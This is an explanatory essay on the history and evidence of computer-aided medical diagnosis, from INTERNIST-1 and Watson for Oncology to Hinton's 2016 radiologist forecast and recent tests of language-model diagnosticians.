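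A profile listed the findings that can occur in a disease, each with two ratings. The evoking strength was how strongly the finding should make a doctor suspect the disease, and the frequency was how often patients with the disease have it. Each finding also had an import, the same for every disease, for how much it needed explaining. The program turned these ratings into points:

| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
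|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has a finding in the profile (evoking strength) | +1 | +4 | +10 | +20 | +40 | +80 |
| Patient lacks a finding in the profile (frequency) | n/a | −1 | −4 | −7 | −15 | −30 |
| Patient has a finding outside the profile (import) | n/a | −2 | −6 | −10 | −20 | −40 |

Suppose a patient has jaundice, tenderness over the liver and a history of alcoholism, but no fever. On the published profile, alcoholic hepatitis gets 4 + 10 + 10 = 24 points for the three findings and loses 15 because most people with the disease have a fever. If the patient also has a finding of import 3 that the profile doesn't list, the score drops by another 10, to −1.

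The program judged a disease only by the gap between its total and those of its competitors, so a low total didn't rule it out. Two diseases counted as competitors if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. The program accepted the highest-scoring disease if it was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, and otherwise usually asked for more findings. After accepting a disease, it set aside the findings that the disease explained and started again on the rest, so it could diagnose several diseases in one patient.

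Miller and colleagues tested the program on case conferences from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. At these conferences an expert works through a hard case before colleagues, and a pathologist then gives the answer. The program received only the findings that the expert had. The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses:

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital's doctors | Expert discussants |
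|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated firmly | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, stated tentatively | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diseases named that the patient didn't have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program got 25 right, the hospital's doctors 28 and the discussants 35. The gap between the program and the hospital's doctors is too small to mean much, so the result was impressive for such a simple scoring scheme.

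But the team had started with 42 cases and dropped 23 because the program had no profile for at least one of the major diagnoses. Dropping them was reasonable for testing the scoring method, since no program can name a disease missing from its files, but it made the program look more accurate than it would be in practice, where doctors can't choose patients by disease. The team estimated that its profiles covered 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. At 75%, all the diagnoses of a patient with three major ones would be covered only 42% of the time (0.75³). Miller and colleagues concluded that the program wasn't reliable enough for clinical use.

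### Why doctors didn't use these programs

In 1987 Schwartz returned to his forecast with Patil and Szolovits, two computer scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, they reported that few if any programs were actively advising doctors, and they spent most of the article explaining why.

Systems like MYCIN became harder to manage as they grew. Anyone writing their seemingly independent rules had to anticipate how each one would interact with all the others, and new rules often interfered with old ones in unexpected ways. Most successes with rule-based systems had come outside medicine, in jobs such as diagnosing faults on telephone lines, where mistakes are less serious. The successes in medicine were in narrow tasks such as interpreting lung-function tests.

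Programs that matched patients to disease profiles had trouble with atypical cases and with illnesses that change over time. They also couldn't account for how one disease, or an earlier treatment, alters the signs of another. INTERNIST-1 could not record the order in which symptoms appeared. Its most common error in the 1982 test, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it attributed a patient's low potassium to a brain disorder caused by liver failure. Low potassium can help bring on that disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium.

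Poor explanations were another obstacle. The profile-matching programs couldn't justify their conclusions, and Schwartz and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect a doctor to rely on such a program. MYCIN could display the rules behind its advice, but the rules recorded what experts do without explaining why. Pople (1982) objected in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems* that many programs assumed a well-structured problem, whereas much of a doctor's difficulty lies in working out what the problem is.

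The programs were also slow to use. One case took 60 to 90 minutes, because the doctor had to translate it into the program's vocabulary, type it in and wait (Miller, 2010, *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Projects*).

Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, criticized the oracle model, in which a doctor brings a case to the machine, answers its questions and otherwise defers to it. This wastes the doctor's skill as an observer. As Miller says, few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a hard case, and they usually want help with one part of it. Miller and Masarie put part of the blame on their own early ambitions. Shortliffe, in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, agreed with much of their criticism, although it applied to his own program too.

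The Pittsburgh team therefore rebuilt INTERNIST-1 as Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a set of tools for a personal computer. Given a fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, QMR quickly listed 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top. It went on sale in the early 1990s, but sales later faltered, and by 2010 nobody was selling it. Miller suspects that buyers got too little training, since an hour's lecture wasn't enough for even highly capable doctors to use it productively. The profiles also required a lot of labor, with two to four weeks of full-time work for each new one and about 50 person-years to build and maintain the whole collection.

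### What 2000 brought

Schwartz and colleagues kept the original date of 2000. They wrote that, if research continued, it "still seems possible" that a range of programs that could greatly assist doctors would be available by then, though probably not much sooner. But they had made the forecast easier to meet. They described the 1970 article as predicting "a powerful extension of the physician's intellect" and left out its mention of replacing some of the doctor's work. They put much of their hope in programs that reasoned from causes. Such a program could detect, for example, that a patient hadn't lost enough blood to explain how severe their anaemia was, and search for a second cause.

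Several diagnostic programs were available by 2000, including QMR, Iliad and DXplain. Miller (1994), in *Medical diagnostic decision support systems*, accepted that no single program was in widespread use, but thought this was a misleading summary of the field.

In 1994 Eta Berner and colleagues tested four of these programs on 105 difficult cases, and the correct diagnosis appeared somewhere in the program's list in 52% to 71% of cases. In 1999 Charles Friedman and colleagues had 216 faculty doctors, trainees and medical students work through cases alone and then with QMR or Iliad. Their own lists included the correct diagnosis 39.5% of the time before they consulted the program and 45.4% afterwards, a gain of about one case in 17. The programs did help, but not enough to justify the phrase "greatly assist".

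Even the easier forecast of 1987 came only partly true. The 1970 forecast came true for a few narrow tasks, such as the first reading of an electrocardiogram, but failed for the difficult diagnoses that most interested Schwartz. In electrocardiography and lung-function testing, the computer gets its data directly from an instrument, so no one has to describe the patient to it.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

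Computer-aided detection software for mammograms, the X-rays that doctors use to screen for breast cancer, marks suspicious spots on the image. The radiologist looks at these spots again before deciding whether to recall the woman for more tests. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first such system in 1998.

Early results were encouraging. In 2001, Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey reported on 12,860 mammograms that radiologists had read first without the software's marks and then with them. With the marks, the radiologists found 49 cancers instead of 41 and called back 7.7% of women for more tests instead of 6.5%. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, raised its payment for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

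Larger studies of everyday practice were less favourable. In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of 429,345 mammograms from 43 centres, seven of which had introduced the software. At those seven, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The share of cancers they caught rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that could easily have been due to chance.

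In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues published another study, covering about 625,000 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and they cleared almost the same share of healthy women either way. Neither study assigned the software at random, so the centres or radiologists using it may have differed in other ways. But the 107 radiologists in Lehman's study who had worked both with and without the software also caught fewer cancers when they used it.

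The design of the 2001 study may explain its result. Radiologists had to finish their own reading before they saw any marks, so the marks could only add to what they had found. In a busy clinic, a radiologist who expects the software to catch cancers may look less carefully. False marks are also far more common than true ones. Early systems put roughly two false marks on each woman's images, so a radiologist screening 1,000 women would have to dismiss about 2,000 false marks to find about four or five cancers.

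The software did better in Britain, where two people normally read each mammogram. In a 2008 trial with 31,057 women, Fiona Gilbert and colleagues found that one reader with the software caught 198 of 227 cancers, while two readers without it caught 199. The single reader recalled slightly more women. So the software could plausibly have replaced a second reader, even though American radiologists who already worked alone did not measurably benefit from it.

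### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson, a system for answering questions in ordinary language, beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In March 2012 IBM and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York announced a version to help doctors choose cancer treatments. They planned to try it with a few cancer specialists late that year and distribute it more widely in late 2013. IBM began selling Watson for Oncology in about 2014, so the forecast date was only slightly early.

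A doctor entered the patient's details, and the program sorted possible treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid. Like MYCIN, it was more for choosing treatments than for making diagnoses. Its advice came largely from training by specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering.

Most published studies measured how often Watson agreed with local doctors. S. P. Somashekhar and colleagues reported in 2018 that in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases, cancer specialists at an Indian hospital chose a treatment that Watson listed as recommended or acceptable. In China, Na Zhou and colleagues found in 2019 that agreement ranged from 96% for ovarian cancer to 12% for stomach cancer. Local drugs and customs may explain some of the low figures. But even high agreement is weak evidence that Watson was useful, because a program that always agreed with the doctors would never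 change a treatment.

In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that listed unsafe and incorrect recommendations by Watson for Oncology. In one test case, the software suggested giving a man who was bleeding severely a drug that can cause serious bleeding. According to the documents, the errors came from training the software on small numbers of invented patients instead of real ones. A separate Watson project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had already stopped without reaching routine care, after costing about $62 million. IBM had given up on Watson for Oncology by early 2022, when it agreed to sell its Watson Health data and software.

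### From tests to practice

The early evidence for all four programs relied on measures that were easier to collect than the benefit to patients. Specialists approved of MYCIN's prescriptions, INTERNIST-1 named diseases in cases its makers had screened, mammography software marked cancers radiologists had missed, and Watson agreed with hospital doctors. To learn whether a program is worth using, researchers have to compare doctors who have it with similar doctors who don't, under ordinary conditions. The first large comparison of this kind for mammography software in the United States came nine years after the software was approved.

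The programs also failed at different stages. MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 never left the laboratory, and INTERNIST-1's makers acknowledged that it wasn't ready. IBM sold Watson for Oncology to hospitals in several countries before anyone had shown that it improved treatment. Mammography software spread fastest, because it needed no typing and insurers paid for it. A forecast in 1998 that most American radiologists would soon use it for screening would have been right, but the software did not make them more accurate.

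## What did Geoffrey Hinton predict about radiologists, and what happened to the profession?

Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known forecast about radiology on 27 October 2016, about a year after Constance Lehman's unfavourable study of mammography software. Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and Google, had helped to invent the methods behind deep learning, and in 2024 he won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. He was speaking in Toronto at a conference on machine learning and business that the Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-up companies, held at the Rotman School of Management. Jurvetson (2016), the investor who chaired his panel, lists the other speakers in *deep thinkers on deep learning* as Yoshua Bengio, Richard Sutton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, all prominent AI researchers.

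In a video that still circulates, Hinton compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning would do better than radiologists. His reason, quoted in the forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, was that deep learning "can get a lot more experience". He added that it might be ten years, "but we've got plenty of radiologists already", according to The New Republic's transcription. Published transcriptions of the video differ by only a few words.

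His two deadlines were therefore 27 October 2021 and 27 October 2026, and both have passed.

### A forecast, an implication and some advice

Hinton put dates only on his capability forecast, that deep learning would do better than radiologists. He implied an employment forecast, that hospitals would stop needing radiologists, when he compared the profession to a coyote in mid-air, which will fall whether it knows it or not. His call to stop training radiologists was advice, and it is sound only if the employment forecast is right.

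Listeners soon conflated Hinton's prediction about AI with his advice to stop training radiologists. Zhang (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference*, reported that Hinton had told students not to become radiologists because the jobs would be gone within five years, and described this as a joke Hinton often made. The economist Joshua Gans, who was also in the audience, separates the prediction from the advice. He thinks the real prediction was that AI would take over the diagnostic task, a subject on which Hinton was an expert. In Gans's view, whether to stop training radiologists depended on many things outside Hinton's expertise.

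As Gans remembers it, nobody on stage objected. Sutton nods in the video, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. Later in the session, Jurvetson asked Salakhutdinov how soon people could talk naturally with machines, and Bengio joked that serious scientists don't give timelines.

### The reasoning

Hinton didn't spell out his argument, but what he said then and afterwards allows a fair reconstruction:

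1. A radiologist's job is to read images.
2. Reading images is a matter of recognizing patterns.
3. Deep learning gets better at recognizing patterns as it sees more examples, and it can see far more of them than a person can.
4. So deep learning will soon read images better than radiologists do, and there will be little left for radiologists to do.

In 2016 the third step had the best evidence, since deep learning already dominated image recognition. Hinton told the conference that deep learning would help with any prediction problem that had a lot of data. He also expected machines to be more consistent than radiologists. The University of Toronto reports his example of a tumour that several radiologists measure over some months. One might record 1.9 cm and another a different number because they measure slightly differently, which makes it hard to tell whether the tumour is growing.

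The proviso about data matters in medicine. A radiologist who reads 175 studies a shift, 200 shifts a year, for 30 years will see about a million. A program could in principle be trained on many more, pooled from many hospitals. But the large public collection of chest X-rays that the US National Institutes of Health released in 2017 held only about 112,000 images, and there are far fewer for many rarer conditions. The images also need correct labels, and Data Skeptic's *Are radiologists being replaced by AI?*, an early response to Hinton, pointed out that doctors often disagree about what an image shows.

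The second step leaves out the patient. Wachter, in *Premature Autopsy*, remembers the first years of AIDS, when a lung infection called *Pneumocystis* pneumonia sometimes showed up on an X-ray as no more than a faint smudge. His hospital's chest radiologist would call such an image normal if the patient was a straight man of 50, and *Pneumocystis* if he was a gay man of 26. A program that sees only the image can't do this. (One that also reads the medical record might, and Wachter thinks that this obstacle can be overcome.)

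The first step was the weakest. Gans quotes the writer Deena Mousa's estimate that diagnosis takes up only about a third of radiologists' time. John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert at the University of California, San Francisco, told Wachter that the people making these predictions "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology".

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion about jobs depends on two further assumptions that Hinton didn't argue for: that hospitals would adopt the software quickly, and that the number of scans wouldn't grow enough to keep every radiologist busy.

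### Others who said much the same

Others made similar predictions. A month before Hinton, Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel predicted in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that machine learning would displace much of the work of radiologists and of anatomical pathologists, who examine tissue. They argued that both groups mostly interpret digital images, which a hospital can feed straight to an algorithm. They expected this to take years rather than decades. Their wording is more careful than Hinton's, because software can displace much of a group's work without putting anyone out of a job. Their forecast is also harder to score, because its time frame arguably extends to 2036.

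The investor Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had been making such forecasts for longer. In 2012 he wrote that technology would replace 80% of what doctors do, another claim about tasks. In 2017 he went further and said the role of the radiologist would be obsolete in five years. When that deadline passed in 2022, hospitals were still hiring and training radiologists.

Several people disagreed with Hinton at the time, though most of them accepted that the software would get very good. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist, argued in *JAMA* in December 2016 that radiologists and pathologists should leave routine pattern-spotting to software and become "information specialists", who interpret its findings in light of everything else about the patient. Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) in November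 2016 that AI would augment radiologists rather than make them obsolete (RSNA, *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology*, 2016). Gans and two co-authors discussed Hinton's statement in their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*. They listed five roles that would remain for people, at least in the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take and overruling the machine. But they left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill them.

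The dispute in 2016 was mainly about the role of a radiologist, so Jha, Topol and Dreyer could be right about employment even if Hinton was right about deep learning.

### Radiologists since 2016

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The population grew somewhat more slowly. The Decoder reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group that uses a lot of AI, went from about 260 radiologists in 2016 to more than 400, but one rich employer can grow by hiring radiologists from others.

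Employers want more radiologists than they can find. The recruitment site RadBoard.io counted 7,469 active job postings in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. This count is rough because one vacancy can appear as several postings, and there is no matching count for 2016. Rising pay also suggests a shortage. The average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than a year before, according to a survey by the medical site Medscape. Mousa gives a lower average for 2025, $520,000, but even that is 48% above the 2015 average. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so the real increase on her figures is closer to 10%.

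Training places are the best test of whether anyone took Hinton's advice, because the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which matches new doctors with hospitals, counts them every year. The 2016 column below comes from a student forum thread, *81 unfilled radiology spots this year*, which quotes the NRMP's *Results and Data* (2016). The other columns are totals of NRMP figures reported by AuntMinnie (2026), a radiology news site. They exclude nuclear medicine and the few places reserved for people who are already doctors.

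| US training places offered | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic radiology | 1,133 | 1,129 | 1,149 | 1,162 | 1,208 | 1,239 |
| Interventional radiology | 14 | 168 | 176 | 188 | 202 | 238 |
| Total | 1,147 | 1,297 | 1,325 | 1,350 | 1,410 | 1,477 |
| Share of diagnostic places filled | n/a | 99.9% | 100% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

The total number of residency places has risen by 29%. Much of the growth in interventional radiology, which uses imaging to guide procedures such as unblocking an artery, reflects a new route into the specialty. Doctors used to enter it after a diagnostic residency. Diagnostic radiology, the kind Hinton was talking about, had no more places in 2022 than in 2016. The number has since grown by a tenth, during the years when AI improved fastest.

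Britain is also short of radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated in its 2024 census that the country had 29% fewer clinical radiologists than it needed. The College represents radiologists and makes its own estimate of the need, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but the College would be unlikely to report such a large shortage if Britain had too many radiologists.

The employment forecast had failed by the five-year deadline, and it has also failed at ten years. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, a commentary by Jones and Patrick O'Donnell (2026), described radiologists as still in demand a month after the ten-year mark. The shortage of 600 people it highlights in the San Francisco Bay Area is of technologists, who operate the scanners. None of these numbers supports even the much weaker forecast that the profession would have begun to shrink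 by now.

### Was the advice reasonable?

If American hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and offered no places in diagnostic radiology from 2017 on, the first missing class would have been the one finishing in 2022, since training usually takes five years after medical school. By the end of 2026, the country would have lost five classes of about 1,130 people each, or some 5,600 radiologists, on top of its current vacancies.

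Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad even given what was known in 2016. It made some sense on his own premises, because people already in training would have kept qualifying until 2021, and the existing workforce could probably have covered the gap if machines took over by 2026 at the latest. But if the machines didn't take over, patients would wait longer for their results, and the first replacement radiologists would take at least five years to train. That is worse than having some doctors retrain because hospitals trained too many radiologists. Such advice needs near-certainty about future jobs, and Hinton was unsure by a factor of two about when deep learning would even be good enough.

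### Did the forecast put students off?

Wachter thinks Hinton's words had consequences. He writes that graduates of US medical schools filled only 41% of American radiology residency places in 2020 because students had decided the career was too risky. A doctor in training who was in college in 2016 agrees in the New Republic, and remembers a stream of articles about the end of radiology.

Surveys from the time give this some support. Bo Gong and colleagues questioned 322 Canadian medical students for a study published in 2019, and about two-thirds agreed that AI would reduce the demand for radiologists. Of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice, one in six said they had ruled it out because of anxiety about AI. Cherry Sit and colleagues surveyed 484 British students for a 2020 study, and 49% said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. But students who care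 about AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, and those who say they are less likely to choose radiology may still choose it. Neither survey can separate Hinton's influence from everything else students were reading about AI.

The 41% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wachter's article gives no source for it and no figure for the years before Hinton spoke. American students had already been turning away from radiology in the early 2010s, when newly trained radiologists struggled to find jobs. Wachter also reports that the number of US students choosing diagnostic radiology nearly doubled between 2020 and 2024, even though ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period. If fear of AI had been the main thing keeping students away, they would likely have stayed away then, so jobs and pay probably mattered more.

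Hinton may well have put some students off radiology, but he is much less likely to have reduced the number of radiologists. That number depends on how many training places hospitals offer, and other applicants can take the places that wary students leave. In 2026, 1,741 people applied for the 1,083 diagnostic places that start in the second year after medical school, and only 25 places went unfilled across both types of diagnostic place. However, Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025) reports that the pool of radiology applicants shrank that year while the number of places rose.

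### Hinton's explanations

Hinton has explained the error several times, and his explanations are not entirely consistent. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had meant only image analysis and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

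He gave more detail that July, in an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). He said he had never meant that radiologists would have no work left, such as advising patients about treatment. He had expected AI to interpret most medical images within about five years, "with radiologists just checking up on them". He conceded that this deployment forecast had failed, partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical profession is. He thought he was out "by about a factor of three". When the interviewer worked out that this meant 2031, Hinton replied that he hadn't meant exactly three.

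This account fits what Hinton said about deep learning, but if he expected radiologists to go on checking images and talking to patients, he had no reason to advise an end to their training.

In *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), a June interview for the show Big Technology, Hinton said he hadn't known enough about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on a former doctoral student with a medical degree, who didn't particularly like people and so took a job in which he only interpreted scans. If that was Hinton's picture of a radiologist in 2016, then he did think reading images was more or less the whole job, and his call to stop training radiologists follows from that. This explanation is more candid and more convincing than the one from 2025.

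His other explanation in 2026 was that health care is elastic, meaning that people use more of it as it gets cheaper. He said that as AI helps radiologists read scans faster, the cost falls and doctors order more scans, so the radiologists stay busy.

Faster reading can increase demand for scans by making them cheaper, but the effect would have to be very strong to keep all radiologists employed by itself. If a hypothetical scan costs $400, including $100 for the reading, and AI halves the reading time, the price falls to $350, or by 12.5%. Each radiologist can now read twice as many scans, so the number of scans has to double to keep them all employed, and a 12.5% price cut rarely doubles demand. The argument works better where radiologists' time limits the number of scans, because faster reading then shortens the queue directly. Even so, it can't explain much of the past ten years unless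 AI has already made reading a lot faster, and Wachter reports that most radiologists don't find that today's tools make them more efficient, except for tools that screen for a single disease.

Hinton also said in that interview that he hadn't thought of the forecast as a public statement, and that it was "just a lecture at a hospital". The famous version comes from a video of him on stage at a conference. He may have been remembering another occasion, since Zhang heard it as a joke he told often. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists perhaps consulted on a few difficult ones. Asked whether there would then be fewer radiologists than today, he said he didn't know for sure.

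## How well does AI diagnose disease now?

Hinton's forecast about jobs failed, but the part he put dates on was that deep learning would do better than radiologists, and only tests of accuracy can settle that. Researchers have tested diagnostic AI on written cases, collections of old images, simulated patients and real patients in clinics. Tests on written cases are quick, so they cover fairly recent models. Trials in clinics come closest to measuring what would happen to patients, but they can take years, and the software is often out of date by the time the results appear.

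### Written cases

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper, turned 304 recent case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on earlier conferences of the same kind. The doctor or program sees two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders medical tests. A language model with the full case file answers, and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the published case doesn't mention a medical test that was ordered, the model makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the idea was wrong. Another language model grades the final diagnosis, and accepts it if the treatment would be nearly the same as for the published one.

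Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests and one checks for mistakes. Running on OpenAI's o3 model, MAI-DxO diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly at an estimated cost of about $2,400 per patient. o3 by itself got 78.6% right for about $7,850, so the main benefit of using a single panel was the lower cost. Several panels working in parallel got 85.5% right for about $7,200.

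The 21 doctors in the comparison averaged 19.9%, and the best got 41%. All were generalists from the United States or Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines or other outside sources, because the answers are online. In practice, a generalist with such a patient would look things up, ask a colleague or call in a specialist.

*Science* published a later version of the study in October 2026, in which the doctors could use textbooks and the internet, according to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). On the journal cases, MAI-DxO scored 83.2% and the doctors scored 36.1%, as reported in International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). On 325 emergency cases, which should be closer to everyday medicine, they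 scored 80.3% and 46.8%. The program's lead on the journal cases therefore fell from about four to one to a little over two to one, which is still a large lead over generalists working alone.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two senior doctors, using the text of records from 76 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Two other doctors graded the lists of possible diagnoses and could seldom tell which came from the model. The table gives the share of patients whose list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

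| Stage of the visit | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's advantage over the doctors was largest at triage, when the least information was available. At admission, it led the better doctor by two patients out of 76. The comparison included only two doctors, and the graders gave the same score only 54% of the time. In a separate experiment with teaching cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss. The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, but the version published in *Science* dropped "Superhuman" from the title.

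### Collected images

Tests on images work in much the same way. Using scans for which they believe they have the correct reading, researchers compare the software's answers with those of doctors. Researchers usually report sensitivity, the share of diseased patients correctly flagged, and specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared.

By 2019, deep learning detected disease in medical images about as well as health professionals did. Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues pooled 14 studies that had tested both on the same images, and found sensitivities of 87.0% for the software and 86.4% for the professionals. In 2021, Jarrel Seah and colleagues reported that their program, tested on 2,568 chest X-rays, was significantly more accurate than 20 radiologists working without it on 117 of 124 findings. The company that made the software paid for the study.

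In breast screening, AI at first did worse than radiologists. Karoline Freeman and colleagues reviewed the evidence in September 2021, a month before Hinton's five-year deadline. In the three large studies they reviewed, 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together.

Newer software has done better. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from the British health service. The system caught 54.1% of cancers, against 43.7% for the first doctor to read each mammogram, and correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, against 95.2% for the doctor. Both detection rates look low because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared long after the mammogram. Some of those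 cancers would have been invisible or absent when the mammogram was taken.

General-purpose models are weaker on images than on text. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) is a set of 50 difficult scans. Radiologists diagnosed 83% of them, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model scored 51%. Its lead over the trainees is about three scans, which is too few to mean much, but a 21-point rise in two months suggests that any score on this test will soon be out of date.

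*Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) found similar results for general models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.92 points on radiology cases and 1.33 on neurology cases, while GPT-5, set to reason for longer, averaged 1.10 and 1.38. The second version of RadLE also records how confident models say they are, and many gave wrong diagnoses with full confidence, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. A hospital could work around a weak model by sending the scans it is unsure about to a doctor, but this fails if the model is always certain.

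Specialist software can now draft whole radiology reports. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the developer's account of one such model, says that most work in the field concerns chest X-rays or a single type of scan. Far fewer products can issue a report with no doctor involved. The best-known is ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit. Since 2022, European regulations have allowed it to sign off chest X-rays that it classifies as normal, while radiologists read the rest.

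In 2023, Louis Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on X-rays of 1,529 Danish patients. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and wrongly cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones. The radiologists' original reports had missed more than a quarter of the abnormal X-rays, though a much smaller share of the urgent problems. ChestLink was much safer than the radiologists, but it achieved this by declining to judge more than nine in ten X-rays.

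### Simulated patients

Google's AMIE, a language-model system for medical conversations, tries to diagnose patients by questioning them, rather than from written cases that already contain the relevant facts. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Tao Tu and colleagues tested it with actors who played patients in 159 scenarios. The actors exchanged typed messages with either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors, without knowing which. Specialists who read the conversations preferred AMIE on 30 of 32 measures, including diagnostic accuracy, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26.

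Typing suits a chatbot better than a doctor, who normally sees and examines the patient. The actors had also learned a script, so they knew what was wrong with them and could describe it clearly.

In a study published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave short medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public and asked them to work out what might be wrong, using either a chatbot or whatever they normally used. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people without them. Some chatbot users left out important details, and others didn't take up the right suggestion when they got it.

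### Working clinics

AMIE has since talked to real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 people chatted with it before an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic, while a doctor watched by video in case it said something dangerous. The doctor never had to stop a conversation. Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the medical records of the 98 patients who attended their appointments. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%.

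Reviewers who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as those of the clinic's own staff, but the staff's treatment plans were more practical and cheaper. The staff had received AMIE's conversation and its list of diagnoses before the appointment, so their diagnoses weren't independent of AMIE's. The patients were also a select group, because they needed a computer and good English, and the researchers excluded mental health problems and pregnancy.

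The largest study of a language model in ordinary care took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. A tool built on an OpenAI model checked clinicians' notes during visits and warned them of possible mistakes. In 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues, some of them from OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits where clinicians had the tool.

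The reviewers saw only the notes, and the tool also prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, so part of the improvement may reflect better note-taking rather than better care. There was no significant difference in how many patients later said they didn't feel better. This is still better evidence than any score on journal cases, because it comes from busy clinicians treating ordinary patients.

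AI has done one narrow diagnostic task without a doctor since 2018. That year the US Food and Drug Administration approved IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. In the trial behind the approval, staff at ten primary care clinics took the photographs, and the program detected the disease in 87% of patients who had it and correctly ruled it out in 91% of those who didn't.

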